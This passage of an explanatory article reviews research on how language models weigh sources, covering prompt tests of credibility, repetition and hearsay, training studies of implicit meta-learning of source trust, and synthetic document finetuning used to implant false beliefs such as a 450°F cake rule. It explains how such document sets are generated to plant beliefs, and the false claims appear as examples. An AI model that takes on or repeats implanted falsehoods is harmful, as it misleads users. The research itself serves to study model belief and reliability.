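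The models might also have doubted that the site had given the answer the prompt attributed to it. To test this, Ashkinaze and colleagues repeated 2,000 trials each with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified the site's answer, and in another they presented the answer as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037.

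### Invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests how 13 open-weight models choose between conflicting claims from different sources. It uses invented facts and sources, so that only the source can give a model a reason to prefer one claim. In one example, two tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim and agree on everything except her date of birth. One table comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a different type of source, such as a social media user. The model has to choose a date.

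The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, both with and without the names of the sources. The preference for the source of table A is

P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

averaged over thousands of pairs, with the tables in both orders. If a model gives the first date a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when the registry vouches for that date and a stranger for the other, its preference for the registry is 15 points.

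All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then named people and social media users, and 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The ranking held under several changes to the wording, and when models could reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most models rarely gave that reply, even when neither table had a source.

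The ranking makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry exists to record. Schuster and colleagues matched each government agency to its subject, so the advantage of governments may come partly from the agency being responsible for that subject. They didn't test agencies making claims outside their responsibilities.

Models also favoured more popular sources. They preferred newspapers with a circulation above 25,000 to those below 5,000, and social media users with more followers to those with fewer. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the same circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models were not just drawn to large numbers. A person's academic title, age and gender made little difference. Medical rank had a strong effect on exam questions, but academic title may matter less here because a doctorate doesn't help someone know a fact like Sarah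 Kim's birthday.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. They compared the replies with the models' choices between facts in 195 cases, one for each combination of a model and a contrast such as old against young. In 139 cases, the models stated the same preference that their choices showed, but more strongly. In 38 cases, they stated the opposite preference. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured facts from younger people over facts from older ones, but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models' stated preferences were also more alike than the preferences shown by their choices. Developers can't rely on asking a model which sources it favours.

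### Two copies of one claim

The preference for governments was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users and strengthened the users' side in three ways. The table shows the average shift in the models' preferences after each change, in percentage points.

| Support for the users' version | Copies of the table | Users named | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
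| One user, with the table shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |
| Two users, named above a single table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Two users, with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |

Whenever the users' table appeared twice, all 13 models chose the users' version over the government's. When the table appeared once but came from two users, the models still chose the government's version. Repeating the table raised the preference for the users' version by about 28 to 30 points, while adding a second user raised it by only 4 to 6.

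A Bayesian listener would do nearly the opposite. One report from the earlier coin-flipping source raises the listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%. Agreement from a second, independent source of the same kind would raise it to 94%, while a copy of the first report would leave it at 80%. Schuster and colleagues compare the models' preference for repeated claims to the illusory truth effect in people. The preference may have a simpler cause in language models, which learn to predict what comes next, because text that has already appeared twice in a passage is often likely to appear again.

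The researchers told models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking.

Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to imitate the original as it behaves when nothing is repeated. Training tried to minimise

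L = 0.2 × D(original on single tables, copy on single tables) + 0.8 × D(original on single tables, copy on repeated tables)

where D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second teaches it to answer as if the repeated table had appeared only once.

The training examples used only newspapers and named people, and the test used governments and social media users. In the test, the finetuned model also received a prompt about credibility. Repeating a user's table shifted the finetuned model's preference by 7.2 points, compared with 33.2 in the original model. Its preference for governments over users rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. When the other side had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the preference for governments also fell,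 from 29.6 to 21.5.

This remedy makes a model more consistent but doesn't improve its preferences, since the copy learns to favor whatever the original favored. The researchers tried it on only one model, and the repeated tables were identical, so a simple program could have deleted the duplicates. People reword what they copy on the web, and nobody knows yet whether the training would work on reworded copies.

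### How both results can be right

Both tests included Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the contrasting results. The tests differed in how much the source could matter.

Suppose that a government's backing multiplies the odds of a claim by 4. If a model gives two dates equal probability, backing for one of them raises its probability from 50% to 80%. If the model gives a claim a probability of only 1%, the same backing raises it to about 4%, and the model's answer stays the same. Schuster and colleagues kept their models near even odds, while Ashkinaze and colleagues often had theirs choose between a number they had learned and one that was plainly wrong.

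The measurements also differed. In the test with invented sources, a rise in probability from 50% to 65% counts as a preference. In the test with news sites, the model gave a single number, which a change of that size might not have affected.

The two tests also required different knowledge. A model can infer the type of source from the phrase "Civil Registry", but it can't infer from a news site's name whether the reporters check their facts, so it has to recall that from training. All 132 real sites were news outlets, so models couldn't separate them by type, and the invented newspapers had no record to recall. In both tests, popular news outlets had more influence than obscure ones. Together, the results suggest that models respond to a source's type and prominence, but hardly at all to how often it has been right.

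The models in Guan's village experiment could use a forecaster's record because the prompt listed it, whereas a real news outlet's record is scattered across the training data.

### When nobody contradicts a bad source

Some differences between sources are obvious without detailed knowledge of their records. Fan fiction, for example, is a poor place to look up a government budget. In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models act on such differences.

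GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute's budget as $11 billion, while a mother in a short story recalls it as $9.5 billion. Each document had a web address, and the prompt also included irrelevant pages like those a search might return. The models had instructions to ignore sources they couldn't trust.

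The models faced three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained an answer to the question, and the models should have said "I don't know". In the second, they had to answer a question when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the third, they had to write a factual summary from two documents, leaving out anything that appeared only in the unreliable one. The table shows how often the models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if there was one, was Britannica.

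| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradicted by Britannica | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's figure over the story's, so it could tell which source was better. When the story was the only source, o3 repeated its figure nearly every time. Human readers also pay more attention to sources when the sources disagree. Repeating a poor source when it is the only one is a serious weakness in a chatbot that searches the web, because a false claim about an obscure subject may be the only answer the search returns.

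It is less clear that the models believed the story. A figure from a novel or short story is weak evidence, but $9.5 billion may still be the best guess available to a listener who knows nothing else about the institute. The models' mistake was giving that guess when the prompt had told them to hold back. If they had stated a probability for the figure, Ahdritz and Kleiman could have distinguished misplaced belief from a failure to follow instructions.

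Gemini sometimes recognised a bad source in its written reasoning and used it anyway. In one case, it noted that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source" and planned to use the story only if another document supported it. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Wineburg's student made much the same mistake with the novel.

The test's artificial documents might make the differences between sources too obvious. Ahdritz and Kleiman therefore also paired 413 real Reuters articles with articles on the same subjects from unreliable sites, and inserted a harmless detail that differed between the articles in each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version 28.8% of the time and Gemini 24.0%. Both failed more often than they did on average with the artificial documents. Gemini often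 replied that it didn't know. When the researchers asked it to explain, it usually said that Reuters was more trustworthy but that the documents conflicted.

These models all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The reasoning models did better than the other models when two sources disagreed. Their advantage was smaller in the summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o. When a bad source was the only one given, Gemini was the only reasoning model with an advantage.

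### Users, documents and "someone said"

Models can treat a claim differently depending on whether it is attributed to a user or a document, even when neither is named. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer attributed either to the user or to a document. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. The training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant strengthened this tendency. Llama models gave more weight to users before that training and more weight to documents after it.

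Models accepted suggestions more often when they were labelled as coming from a document, but were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. On average, models that had been wrong accepted a correct answer 87% of the time from a user and 90% from a document. Models that had been right kept their answer against a wrong suggestion 41% of the time when it came from a user and 31% when it came from a document. On Basta and colleagues' scale for telling right challenges from wrong ones, these averages give a d′ of about 0.9 for users and 0.8 for documents. Li and colleagues report that finetuning on varied mixtures of right and wrong claims made models much better at telling them apart.

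Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, made an even smaller change to the wording and tested some much newer models. The prompts described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. In an example from the paper's introduction, the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby would make rain less likely. In the experiment, Jhang introduced the extra information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

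For each scene, Jhang used one piece of information that should raise the probability and one that should lower it. If p(up) and p(down) are the model's estimates after each of them, and p(0) is its estimate beforehand, the average movement in the right direction is

s = ½ [(p(up) − p(0)) + (p(0) − p(down))] = ½ [p(up) − p(down)]

Jhang ran 15 configurations, some of which used the same model with different settings. In all of them, the estimates moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the right direction. In 13 of the 15, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less when the information came from "someone". The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B.

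| Model | Movement after "you learned" | Movement after "someone said" | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high reasoning effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 95% |

We can read the last column roughly as the model's trust in an anonymous speaker. Suppose the model would move all the way if it treated the speaker as certainly right, and not at all if it treated the speaker as certainly wrong. Keeping 79% of the movement then amounts to giving the speaker a 79% chance of being right. That seems reasonable for remarks about everyday scenes, which people have little reason to invent, but Jhang had no human answers to compare it with. The test also gave these newer models no reputation to draw on, because the speaker was anonymous.

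In the seven configurations that Jhang ran first, estimates also moved in the wrong direction more often after "someone said". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened in 12.5% of cases instead of 7.9%. Jhang concludes that the wording changes the direction of movement as well as its size. But models' answers vary somewhat between runs, and this random variation is more likely to reverse a small movement than a large one, so some of the extra reversals could have occurred just because the models gave the claim less weight.

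Several of the newer models discounted hearsay mainly when it lowered the probability of the statement. In gpt-6.1-sol, the "someone said" wording reduced the effect of information that lowered the probability by a third, from 24.7 to 16.5 points, but reduced the effect of information that raised it by only a tenth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same tendency, and the older OLMo-2 showed the opposite. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results. It may be because the information that lowered the probability was also more surprising, such as a water festival on a street full of umbrellas, and a surprising report gives a listener more reason to doubt the speaker.

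## Training a model to trust one of two sources

In the tests with named speakers and news outlets, models read a claim and its source together in one prompt. In training, a source can make a lasting difference only if it affects what the model's weights encode. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) were the first to show clearly that it can, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model on statements from two made-up sources, one that agreed with the rest of the training data and one that contradicted it. When the model later trained on new statements from both, it made more use of those from the source that had agreed.

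The researchers say that a model internalises a text if it treats the content as true when answering related questions. Their example is a text saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A model that has internalised this text will direct a tourist looking for the tower to Rome, while a model that has only learned to repeat it could still direct the tourist to Paris.

### Random tags with a track record

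Krasheninnikov and colleagues started with 4,000 famous people and six facts about each, such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They replaced each person's name with a random string of letters, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and turned the facts into short texts such as "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen".

Other training texts defined the strings. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag, another random string that stands in for the name of a source. In ordinary training data, a web address could identify the source instead. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with a second tag never did. For example, one definition with the second tag linked "abc" to Socrates, but in the question texts abc lived in the UK and died in the 19th century.

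Nothing in the texts identified the reliable tag. The model could learn which one it was only by connecting definitions with questions in separate texts, using what it had already learned about Cleopatra and Socrates. Similarly, Hu and Ho's listener needed to know something about broccoli before judging a stranger by what the stranger said about it.

The model was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and the researchers finetuned it in two stages.

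| Stage | Tag on the definitions | Do questions in the training data agree? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | Always | 1,000 |
| First | Unreliable | Never | 1,000 |
| Second | Reliable | There are no questions | 320 |
| Second | Unreliable | There are no questions | 320 |
| Second | New | There are no questions | 320 |

The remaining people were used for comparisons, including some whose strings had questions but no definition. After the first stage, the model did better on new questions about a string if it had seen a reliable definition of that string than if it had seen no definition. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had partly internalised the unreliable definitions too, even though this could only hurt its predictions.

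The second stage contained only definitions, all for new strings and new people. The researchers then asked about these strings and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition. The model got more answers right for strings with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable one. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with new strings, new tags and a new division of the people, so the result can't depend on a tag that happened to look trustworthy. They call the differences "small but significant" and show them in graphs without stating percentages. When they asked directly for the name behind a string, accuracy was lower, but the gap between the tags was larger.

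A Bayesian reader would accept nearly every new definition with the reliable tag and almost none with the other. If 1,000 definitions with a tag have all proved right, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance that the next is right at 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. If all 1,000 proved wrong, the chance is 0.1%. Some of the model's shortfall probably comes from its difficulty in using one text to answer questions about another, which would limit the gap between the tags even if the model judged them perfectly.

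The model's loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so it learned to reproduce both kinds about equally well. As with the press releases about the drug, the loss didn't show what the model believed. Definitions with the reliable tag moved the model further towards treating xyz as Cleopatra, while those with the unreliable tag taught it more about what definitions with that tag say.

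The second stage had no questions to answer, so nothing in it rewarded this difference. The model must have picked up the habit in the first stage. Learning how to learn is called meta-learning, and researchers usually produce it with special algorithms that search for weights from which later training will work well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their result implicit meta-learning because ordinary next-token training was enough to produce it.

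If the model had simply learned how far to trust each source, definitions with the second stage's new tag, which had no track record, should have influenced it more than those with the unreliable tag and less than those with the reliable one. But on questions that asked for a string's name, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers don't know why. An unfamiliar tag might be surprising and so cause larger changes to the weights, but the loss was nearly the same for all the definitions, which doesn't obviously support that idea. When the researchers trained on both stages' data together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to treat two sources differently than that it learns to give a reliable source extra trust.

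### What strengthens and weakens the effect

In the main experiment, one tag always marked right definitions and the other always marked wrong ones. The researchers also tried giving some wrong definitions the reliable tag and some right ones the unreliable tag. The more often a tag correctly predicted whether a definition would agree with the questions, the more it influenced the model. When each tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether the questions supported each definition.

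At 95% reliability, the model relied too much on the tag. It internalised wrong definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than right definitions with the mostly unreliable one, although the training questions showed which definitions were right. A careful reader who saw xyz defined as Cleopatra, and read elsewhere that xyz was a man, would reject the definition however reliable its tag had been. A model may therefore learn the rare errors of a source that is nearly always right, even when other training texts contradict them.

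Larger models showed a stronger effect. Among Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion weights. The researchers had expected this, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition is wrong. They also found the effect in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. The evidence from T5-3B, a model with a different design, is less clear. The first version of the paper, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), reported the effect in three of four tests with T5-3B. The 2024 version describes the single-stage results as unclear because accuracy was falling. The trend with size suggests that today's much larger models would show a stronger effect, but the largest model tested had only 7 billion weights.

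The effect weakened as the training batches grew. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each change to its weights, and the change reflects their average. The effect practically vanished when each batch held nearly all the data. But as the batches grew, the model also got worse at answering questions of every kind, so large batches may simply have made it learn less.

To see whether the effect depends on pretraining, the researchers trained a small network from scratch on a number puzzle. Each string stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was weak but clear over 50 runs. When the researchers gave the network more questions about each string, it answered 99% of new ones correctly, but definitions stopped making any difference because the questions alone revealed the number. If ordinary text works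 the same way, a model will learn how far to trust a source only where other texts contain enough information to check the source's claims, but not so much that the claims become redundant.

The language models in these experiments trained on the first stage's data 20 times and the second stage's 10 times, whereas models usually see each text once or a few times in pretraining. The researchers also found the effect in an image-recognition network that hardly ever saw the same example twice, so repetition isn't essential. However, that network learned from grids of handwritten digits, which are very different from news text.

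### Why the source has to come before the claim

The definitions in the main experiment gave the tag first, then the string, then the person's name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six possible orders. On questions that asked for the name, they found implicit meta-learning only when the name came last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". When the name came before the string, as in "qwerty Cleopatra xyz", the model did very badly on these questions whichever tag the definition had.

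Because the model learns to predict what comes next, a definition with Cleopatra first teaches it to produce "xyz" after "Cleopatra", but the question requires the reverse. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and it also explains why Gemini could not name Lampinen and colleagues' invented celebrities from their descriptions. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", and it was no more likely to give his name when the prompt asked who had been mayor.

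Research suggests that reversal failures are caused by the order of the training text, not by a failure to understand that the relation works both ways. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removed the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that training models to fill in hidden words worked only if the models had to predict the answer to the reversed question. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries instead of as a single fact.

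Word order matters for sources as well as facts. In the order "xyz Cleopatra qwerty", the model has to predict the name before it reaches the tag. With this order, the researchers found no implicit meta-learning on questions that asked for the name, and a weaker effect than usual on the other questions. News reports often put the source after the claim too, as in "the drug is safe, the company said". A model in training can't skip ahead to the source, as Wineburg's historians did when they looked at a document's attribution before reading the rest.

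Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a related limit when they trained Llama 2 7B on short biographies from two groups of invented newspapers. The model's internal activity differed between the groups when the newspaper's name came at the start of the text, but not when it came at the end. This is partly a result of their measurement, which averaged activity over the whole text, because a model's activity on early words can't reflect a name that comes later.

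### How training could produce the difference

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two main explanations, one about how the model changes during training and the other about how it uses what it has stored.

The explanation based on training is called gradient alignment. Each text has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that text would respond to a small change in each weight. Training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Write g(d) for the gradient of a definition and g(q) for the gradient of a question about the same string. A small training step of size η on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

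−η g(d) · g(q) = −η |g(d)| |g(q)| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If the two point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, it does nothing for the answer.

According to this hypothesis, after the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align with those of their questions. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the first stage only, then computed gradients for definitions and questions it had not yet seen. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of definitions and their questions was higher for the reliable tag. The gradients for that tag were also larger, which strengthens the effect in the formula. The squared distance between gradients was either the same for both tags or larger for the reliable one, probably because larger gradients are further apart even when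 they point in similar directions.

The cosine result comes close to restating what needs explaining. If training on a definition improves the answers more when it has the reliable tag, the formula almost guarantees that the gradients are better aligned, larger or both. It is harder to explain why the first stage aligned them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point to earlier work by Smith and colleagues showing that training in small batches favours weights for which different texts have similar gradients. Aligning the gradients of a reliable definition and its questions does little harm, but doing the same for an unreliable definition makes the model's answers worse. The tendency to align gradients should weaken as batches grow, and implicit meta-learning did weaken with larger batches. But large batches also harmed the model's general performance, so this evidence is only suggestive.

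Under the other explanation, selective retrieval, the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to look up only the reliable ones when answering. It stores new definitions with the reliable tag near the old reliable ones, so it looks them up too.

If selective retrieval were right, the model's internal activity while answering a question about xyz might show which tag had come with xyz. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect the tag from that activity. With the usual word order, the probe did no better than guessing, and it also failed to detect whether the training data had defined the string. The probe worked when the string came before the tag. But implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so it can't depend on the model identifying the tag when it answers, unless the information was there in a form the probe couldn't read. In a July 2024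 post about the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov calls selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated".

The researchers argue that learning to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not" wouldn't explain the result, because training on "qwe isn't Curie" rewards a model only for reproducing those words. They also tried the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model internalised the "is" definitions better when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived.

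The probe's failure may have a human parallel in readers who know from the start that an informant is unreliable, and so don't need to remember this later. The model likewise seems to have taken each source's reliability into account while learning, without keeping an accessible record of the source. If a source it had trusted later turned out to be a fraud, the model would have no easy way to find the beliefs it had taken from that source.

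Models keep some information about where their knowledge came from. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. A probe could identify with about 90% accuracy whether the model had learned about a person in the first set or the last, even for people the probe had not been trained on. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra training, the model could also report which set a string came from, with about 80% accuracy. These experiments were about when the model learned a fact rather than who said it, but the two would coincide if a model learned all of one source's texts in the same period.

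### TechNews and BusinessNews

Berglund and colleagues tested a similar idea with named sources and a much larger model, the 175-billion-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which attributed different behaviors to each chatbot, such as answering in German. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, which matched one of the two outlets. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the finetuned model what the other 20 chatbots do.

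| How often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five runs. In the 75% condition, a model that copied the proportions in its training data would have sided with TechNews three-quarters of the time. A model that tried to be right as often as possible would always have sided with TechNews, and GPT-3 was closer to this second pattern. In the 50% condition, neither outlet was more reliable, so the model should have had no preference. The 60% figure may be due to chance, or the name TechNews may have sounded like a better authority on chatbots.

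These differences are easier to interpret than those in the Cleopatra experiment, but producing them took less inference. The unsourced descriptions were the same kind of text as the outlets' own, so GPT-3 could have learned only that a description without a source usually matches what TechNews wrote. Pythia had to draw conclusions from a definition, for example that if xyz is Cleopatra, xyz was a queen. Berglund and colleagues also tried to test whether a model would act on the more reliable outlet's description, for instance by answering in German, but the results were inconclusive. In a separate experiment without conflicting sources, GPT-3 acted on descriptions only 17% of the time after training on many rewordings of each one, and almost never without the rewordings.

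### Trusting whatever the rest of the data supports

In these experiments, no human labelled a source as reliable or a statement as true. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the models inferred each source's reliability because it would explain which of the source's statements the other texts supported. But the researchers had made the other texts agree repeatedly with one source. For the strings in the Cleopatra experiment, "reliable" meant only that they agreed with the question texts. If the questions had fitted the other tag's definitions, the same training would have taught the model to favour that tag.

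Li and colleagues show that a model can learn to trust whichever source the rest of its training data supports more often. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, one from each of two groups of newspapers. For some of these people, they added biographies without a source, some supporting one version and some the other. They then tested which version the model assigned a higher probability for the remaining people. The model had no preference when the added biographies supported the two groups equally, but when they mostly supported one group, it preferred that group's claims about the remaining people too. It could also learn to distinguish early issues of a single invented newspaper, with volume numbers below 1,000, from later ones. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference took about ten passes through the data to develop fully.

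The same method changed preferences that the model already had from pretraining. Before this training, Llama 2 preferred a claim in newspaper style to a conflicting one in the style of a novel about 64% of the time, and correct spelling to poor spelling about 60% of the time. Formal style is one of the features that Joshi and colleagues thought could help models recognise truthful authors. After training in which the added biographies supported both styles equally, the preference for newspaper style disappeared. When nine out of ten supported the novel style, the model preferred that style instead. Li and colleagues suspect that pretraining creates the original preference in the same way, through agreement with other text, but they didn't test this with a pretraining experiment.

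The supporting biographies were rewordings of the same invented facts, and nothing in them suggested that they came from nine independent witnesses. In Schuster and colleagues' prompts, repeating a claim influenced models far more than having a second person make it. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the same is true in training, but their results show that a model can learn to trust a source without independent support.

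Even without sources, falsehoods compete better with the truth when they are consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small networks on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A network that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and all the errors the problem generator could have made. When the errors were random, the largest network in this test, with 86 million weights, gave it 59%. When the errors for each type of problem all followed a single false rule, networks of every size gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, falling short of 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The networks did not favour the truth over these consistent errors. In another experiment, the truth did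 slightly better than a different false rule, so not every consistent error competes equally well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to use this to teach models which sources to trust, which would help against misinformation. But they also warn that if a conspiracy theory is common in the training data and its believers repeat the same claims, a model that judges sources by their agreement with each other could come to put more trust in the sources that spread it.

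Trust learned in this way can also go out of date. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), small networks learned to solve numerical prediction problems using a hint that was right with probability p. An ideal predictor that had only the hint would weight it by p. The networks used the hints almost ideally when they were as reliable in the test as in training. When the hints' reliability changed, the networks still gave them about the weight that had suited the training data, because a single hint doesn't show how reliable hints have become. A model could likewise keep trusting a news site that was accurate for years but became less reliable after its owner sold it.

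In all of these experiments, the source was easy to identify and had a clear track record. Real institutions appear under many names and in many kinds of text, and other documents confirm or contradict only some of what they say. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used more realistic machine-written documents and found that changing the people and institutions behind a claim had little effect on how strongly models came to believe it.

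## Changing who vouches for a false claim in training documents

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags got their track record from the finetuning data, but a real newspaper or cookery school already has whatever reputation the model learned in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested whether such reputations matter when a model trains on false claims.

### Forty thousand documents about cake

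One false claim in the training documents is that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others are that bakers use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

The method, synthetic document finetuning, starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists kinds of documents that world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes particular documents of each kind, writes them, and then criticises and revises its drafts. This produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each and costs about $80 per claim. Slocum and colleagues added the same number of ordinary web pages, because without them the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from late 2024, to predict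 all this text. The training never rewarded the model for agreeing with the claim when a user asked about it.

They repeated the process for 24 claims, which they sorted by how hard each should be to believe.

| Group | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers heat the oven to 450°F for a cake |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
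| Events before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

### How deep a belief goes

A model might learn to answer "450°F" to a question about cakes without changing in any other way. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured depth of belief, meaning how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining.

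Some of their tests checked whether the model used the claim without being reminded of it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Other tests challenged the claim. The researchers either told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or had a second model argue with it for four turns. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers that didn't clearly fit either. Finally, they trained a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, and applied it to the implanted claim.

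Most of the implanted claims did well on all of these tests. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake documents mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F. Belief in the egregious claims was less robust. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. A stricter classifier, trained partly on implanted claims, could also separate most of the implanted falsehoods from truths. It failed on the most plausible ones, including all five events dated after the model's knowledge cutoff.

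A model's answers to direct questions can mislead, so it is important to test what the model does with a claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a gap between the factual answers of models trained on false documents and the models' decisions that depended on those facts. Truthful corrections restored the right answers but not the right decisions. In a test with misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, models still said that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the posts' inflated number.

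### Swapping the names

For the credibility test, Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise their finished documents, which already cited invented experts and institutes, with as few changes as possible. They then trained a model on each version and compared the results.

| Version | What Claude changed | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Famous names | Put well-known, credible people and institutions in place of the invented ones | No clear difference |
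| Invented names | Put in other believable but invented ones | No clear difference |
| No names | Removed every affiliation and sign of credibility | No clear difference |
| Lay language | Replaced technical terms with everyday words | Lower on some tests |

The cake documents could credit the 450°F rule to the Culinary Institute of America, to an academy that doesn't exist, or to nobody. The model came to believe the claim about equally in each case.

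Lay language lowered belief most on a test that showed the model full accounts of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely to be right. Those accounts were highly technical, so a model that had learned the claim in everyday words may simply have been less familiar with the terms. Claude's lay versions also tended to be more generic and may have lost some of the content along with the jargon. Li and colleagues' Llama 2 favoured newspaper style over that of a novel, so style may well have mattered here too, but this test can't show that it did. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that tests of conflicting evidence separate a source's authority from how persuasively its claim is written. Unlike the lay version, the versions with different names came close to doing that.

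The versions ranged from naming a credible source to naming no source, and none attributed the claim to a source with a bad reputation, such as a hoax site or a company selling high-temperature ovens. The result is evidence that naming a credible source adds little to belief, but we can't tell from it whether naming a disreputable one would have reduced belief.

Famous names may also have had two opposite effects. A leading cookery school's authority would make the advice to bake at 450°F more believable if the school had really given it, but a model that knows how professionals bake has reason to doubt that it did. Anyone can type a famous name into a document, so a careful reader wouldn't give the name much weight without some sign that the institution really made the claim.

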